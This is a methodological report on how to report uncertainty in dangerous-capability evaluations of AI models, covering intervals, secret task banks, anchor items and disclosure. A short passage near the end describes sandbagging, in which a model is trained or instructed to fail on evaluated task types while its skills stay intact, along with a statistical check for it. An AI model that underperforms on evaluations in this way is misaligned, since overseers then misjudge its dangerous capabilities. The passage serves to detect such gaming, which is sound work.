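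Developers have practical reasons for publishing thin evidence. Anthropic points out that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the model already has the safeguards that the threshold requires. The company skips expensive trials with people when a model is unlikely to be more capable than an earlier one. It also applies some biological safeguards before a model reaches CB-2. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all have wider restrictions than Opus 5, although Anthropic has placed none of them at CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets the version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted one. These safeguards and access limits reduce the harm from a false clearance, and so the amount of evidence a developer needs, but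 only to the extent that they work, which a capability test does not measure.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a more general standard for the evidence. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers it. Under the Code, evaluations of models that pose systemic risks should have internal validity (the results are correct for the test setting), external validity (the results are a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside that setting) and reproducibility.

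Anthropic's RNA task has good internal validity because it uses unpublished data, repeated attempts and the same rubric for people and models. Its external validity depends on what the result is used to predict. The result is a reasonable guide to how Opus 5 would do on another attempt at the same problem, a weak guide to how it would do on other design problems, and a very weak guide to whether a team could use it to develop a weapon. A developer can't show that the test has external validity without first saying which of these it wants to predict.

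## What should an evaluation report say about its population?

Developers' system cards usually don't specify which population a score describes. An evaluator who wants to specify it has to decide which intervals to report and how much to argue in prose.

In another hypothetical evaluation, a model makes four attempts at each of 90 tasks and succeeds on 108 of the 360 attempts, or 30%. The between-item variance is 0.15 and the within-item variance is 0.06. The table shows what the evaluator would print under each of four positions on reporting.

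| Position | What the report would give |
|---|---|
| Fixed set only | 30%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 33% for these 90 tasks |
| Superpopulation | 30%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 38% for similar tasks |
| Both | Both intervals and both variances |
| Words | 30%, with no interval for other tasks, and an argument for why these tasks bear on the threat |

### Fixed set or superpopulation

The advantage of a fixed task set is that anyone with the same tasks and model can check the score by repeating the evaluation. The interval assumes only that the attempts are independent, so readers have few assumptions to dispute.

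Ye comes closest to this position. He argues that the spread between problems is not sampling noise, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. But he limits the argument to cases where the test itself is the subject, such as comparing two models on one benchmark or auditing an item bank. When the problems stand in for a wider set of tasks, he accepts the superpopulation as the target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a study of language models as graders, similarly says that its intervals should first be read narrowly, and that a broader reading requires treating the test items as representative of a target population.

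However, no deployment decision is about those 90 tasks. The argument from reproducibility is also weaker for dangerous capability evaluations than for ordinary benchmarks, because outsiders often cannot obtain the tasks or the model version the developer tested.

Miller takes the second position for language model evaluations in general, and suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, along with the number of questions and, where questions come in groups, the number of groups. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, because performance on "relevantly similar" questions is more meaningful than the score on one set. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%.

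The phrase "relevantly similar" is ambiguous. The interval of 74% to 89% applies to whatever items the same writers would produce next, which may not be the items the reader has in mind. A report that gives a superpopulation interval should therefore describe how the evaluator chose the items. ISED asks evaluators to describe their datasets in as much detail as is safe.

### Both figures, or an argument in words

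The third position takes little extra work, since the evaluator can calculate both intervals from the same results. The evaluator can also use the two variances to see how much an attacker could gain by retrying. Retrying doesn't help if the model always solves the same 27 tasks and never the others, but it helps a lot if the model solves every task 30% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues hold this position. They reported both readings because they had not sampled their programming problems from a defined population, and they recommend reporting both variances and the intraclass correlation with the score. NIST asks evaluators to define which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions, but does not require them to report both.

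Before seeing the results, the developer has to say which one-sided upper bound will govern the decision. Otherwise, it could choose the more convenient one. With a threshold of 35%, the bound of 32% for the fixed set would clear the model, but the bound of 37% for similar tasks would not.

People who favour the fourth position would object that the wider interval has no basis, because the probability behind "22% to 38%" describes a random draw of the 90 tasks that never happened. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) comes close to this view. Its protocol requires researchers to specify the process that generates problems instead of treating a benchmark's list as a population. It also requires them to sample the model configurations under test from the declared population if they want to make a probabilistic confidence statement. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing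 models that sort research abstracts, lets researchers omit the interval when they have results for every abstract in a review, since they then have the whole population. They need one if they test a random subset to decide whether the model can handle the rest.

Guidance from government evaluators supports the written argument and does not reject intervals. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude. If a benchmark is only conceptually related to the objective, it recommends using threat models and subject expertise to build evidence for the connection.

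An argument in words can cover doubts that no formula includes, but it doesn't give a numerical range, so nobody can compare it with a threshold or find out later that it was too narrow. A model-based interval can at least be tested, and it would fail if, for example, 90 more tasks gave a score of 55%.

For a threshold decision, the strongest case is for reporting both, provided that the evaluator states in advance which bound will govern the decision. The fourth position is right that the evaluator must still justify in words the inference from similar tasks to the tasks in an attack.

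### A written task frame

Evaluators can also design tests to make a population claim easier to check, most simply by writing the task frame before the tasks. Specialists agree on the attacker, the types of task and each type's share of the threat, and they mark the types they cannot test. Writers then produce tasks in those proportions. If the developer deposits a dated copy of the frame with an outside body, others can compare the finished test with the frame.

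The main drawback is the time required from specialists. If they disagree about the shares, the evaluator can report the score under each proposed set. The frame needs to be revised regularly as attackers' methods change.

A frame can show what an existing question bank covers. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models. They tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 four-choice questions from existing question sets to measure hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. When they classified the questions by capability, they found that only 304 concerned a specific hazard and the other 92% were general science.

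On those 304 questions, 11 of the 12 models scored lower than on the full bank. The average score was 3.8 percentage points lower, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the mix of questions matters little for comparing models but could affect whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. Jin and colleagues defend the mix by arguing that non-expert attackers lack general science knowledge. With a task frame, they would have stated this claim about the threat before anyone saw the scores.

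### Random draws from a sequestered bank

A sequestered bank is a set of tasks that model developers cannot see. An outside body writes or collects the tasks, freezes the list, and draws a random sample only after it has received the model. To let others check the draw, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a task. The random draw justifies an error bar for the whole bank, and secrecy reduces the risk that the model was trained on the answers.

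Suppose the 90 tasks in the example came from a bank of 300. The interval for the bank is then 23% to 37%. The evaluator has paid for 210 tasks that this model never attempts, and running all 300 would have narrowed the interval for similar tasks from plus or minus 8.4 points to plus or minus 4.6. An evaluator might still hold tasks back because they become less useful once the developer's staff may have seen them, which could happen if the developer runs the test or the prompts pass through its servers. A bank of 300 can supply three tests of 90 with no task repeated.

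NIST is building an infrastructure of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), and published a road map for it in July (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and model providers submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. NIST will publish scores with measures of uncertainty.

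The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, so none measures a dangerous capability. NIST plans security adequate for controlled unclassified information, which may not be enough for the most sensitive weapons tasks.

AITE deals with contamination better than with sampling. In the early phases, NIST will select data providers partly by how easily it can integrate their tests. The resulting collection is secret, but it is still a convenience sample of tasks. NIST warns that results "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks, but expects that some generalization might become possible with many more of both.

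### Rotation with anchor items

Even a secret task bank eventually needs new tasks. If they are harder than the old ones, a score of 30% will indicate greater capability than it did the year before. Examination boards handle this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, from one round to the next and using them to put both rounds' scores on the same scale.

The method usually relies on item response theory, which, like the mixed models that NIST tested, gives each AI model an ability (θ) and each item a difficulty (b). In FUSE, the probability of a correct answer to a four-choice question is

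P = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point.

Suppose the evaluator sets zero at the average ability of the models in the first round, and the anchors have an average difficulty of 0. In the second round, the evaluator sets zero at the average ability of a newer group of models, and the same anchors have an average difficulty of −0.8. The anchors haven't changed, so the newer models must be 0.8 stronger on average. The evaluator therefore adds 0.8 to every ability and difficulty from the second round. A new task with a second-round difficulty of 0.3 has a difficulty of 1.1 on the original scale.

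Anchors are the most exposed items because every model attempts them. If the newer models have memorised some, the average might be −1.2, and the evaluator would add 0.4 too much. A model with a true success rate of 50% on an open-ended task would then appear to succeed 60% of the time. Evaluators can look for anchors that have become much easier than the rest, but this check fails if all the anchors have leaked.

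FUSE includes such a procedure, which keeps a fixed subset of questions in the bank at each rotation and calibrates the new questions against that subset. Jin and colleagues have checked this only on synthetic data, because they have not yet rotated the bank.

The other drawback is that calibration requires results from many models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, mostly tests of refusal and truthfulness. They estimated how sharply each item separates stronger models from weaker ones. On one benchmark, the 25 items that most sharply separated the models in one half of the sample kept only 28% of that sharpness in the other half. Adding assumptions that restrain extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%. Jin and colleagues, with only 12 models, avoided the problem by treating all items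 as equally sharp, but that assumption did not fit Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data on any of the eight benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen items could recover the full score on several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. This saving applies to estimating the score on a benchmark's fixed set of items. Ten items that predict the result on 500 others in the benchmark provide no evidence about tasks outside it.

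### A fresh sample for models near the threshold

An evaluator can also reserve part of the task bank for close decisions. If a model's first result is too near the threshold to decide, the evaluator tests it on the reserved tasks, which no model has seen. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws for Astra had a similar purpose, although OpenAI built it after seeing the first score. If the evaluator chooses the reserve at random from the bank at the start, both samples represent the same population.

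As in double sampling, the second chance raises the risk of a false clearance. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold and each test has a 5% risk of clearing it, the total risk is almost 10%. Requiring 97.5% confidence at each stage keeps the total just under 5%. With 60 reserve tasks, four attempts at each and the variances in the example, the model would have to score about ten points below the threshold on the second test to be cleared. The developer pays for 60 tasks that may never be used, and has to replace them once a model has attempted them.

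### A model reporting paragraph

A developer that used these designs could report the made-up evaluation as follows:

> The target population is the work that a small criminal group would ask the model to do inside a mid-sized company's network after a break-in. Before anyone wrote a task, four specialists divided this work into six types and assigned each a share of the threat. An outside laboratory holds a secret bank of 300 tasks, which covers five of the types in those proportions. After receiving the model, the laboratory drew 90 of these at random. A version of the model without refusal training made four attempts at each task, with one prompt and an eight-hour limit, and a program graded the results. The model succeeded on 30% of attempts. The 95% interval is 27% to 33% for these 90 tasks and 22% to 38% for new tasks of the same types, assuming their writers work in the same way (between-item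 variance 0.15, within-item variance 0.06). Under a rule fixed in advance, the model passes only if the one-sided 95% upper bound for new tasks is below 40%. The bound is 37%, so the model passes on the five tested types. The sixth type, sabotage of factory equipment, makes up 15% of the threat and is untested. If the true score on the other types were 37%, a success rate of 57% on sabotage would bring the overall score to the 40% threshold. The intervals do not cover other prompts, longer time limits or attackers who learn which tasks the model does best.

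Readers who disagree with the threshold can use the variances to redo the decision. With a limit of 35%, for example, the model would fail even for the bank, where the upper bound is 36%.

### Hazardous detail and training to the test

A detailed report could help attackers, but most of the paragraph above is safe to publish because it names types of task and no methods. The sentence about sabotage is the most sensitive because it shows what the developer has not tested. The developer could publish the 15% figure and name the type of task only to a government evaluator.

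ISED recommends this kind of layered disclosure, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. For weapons-related datasets, evaluators should share how they created and validated the data, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples, instead of the questions. Jin and colleagues share their framework code and redacted prompt templates on request, and keep the question banks and raw outputs under controlled access.

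*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers publishing at a leading machine learning conference release their materials publicly or show them to confidential reviewers. Researchers who can do neither could still describe their result, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. This would put pressure on developers to arrange confidential review. It could also exclude some of the most relevant evidence, such as live trials of how much a model helps people with weapons. The rule would apply to published papers, so a company or regulator could still act on that evidence.

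Reporting can also help developers train to the test. ISED proposes keeping part of each dataset private, but notes that this substantially reduces the risk only if the private part is large, because developers can generate new training data from whatever is public. A developer may want a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation, and could train the model to refuse or fail on the published task types while leaving related skills intact. Secret tasks of the same types would not reveal this, so the evaluator should also keep some task types out of the public frame.

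Statistical checks offer some protection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution on only some test items, then looked for improbable patterns of answers. Their check detected at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A model that changes its behaviour evenly across all items leaves no such pattern, and detecting the change requires an earlier estimate of the model's ability. The experiment used refusal tests, so the check might work less well on tests of skill.

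### False precision

The other objection is that precise figures make judgements look like measurements. Specialists guessed the 15% for sabotage, and someone chose the 40% threshold. The intervals also leave out sources of error that the evaluator never varied.

Larger tests can make this worse. Messing found in simulations that standard intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because adding items does not reduce the variation from prompts and graders. Suppose different prompts would shift the score in the example with a standard deviation of three points. The 95% interval for similar tasks would then contain the average over all prompts about 89% of the time with 90 tasks, but only 58% of the time with 900.

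The evaluator can reduce the problem by rounding to whole percentage points, listing what the intervals leave out and labelling the shares of the threat as judgements. Testing several prompts would be better, because the interval could then include variation between prompts. If the report omitted the intervals, the developer would still be comparing 30% with 40%, so the decision would be just as precise.
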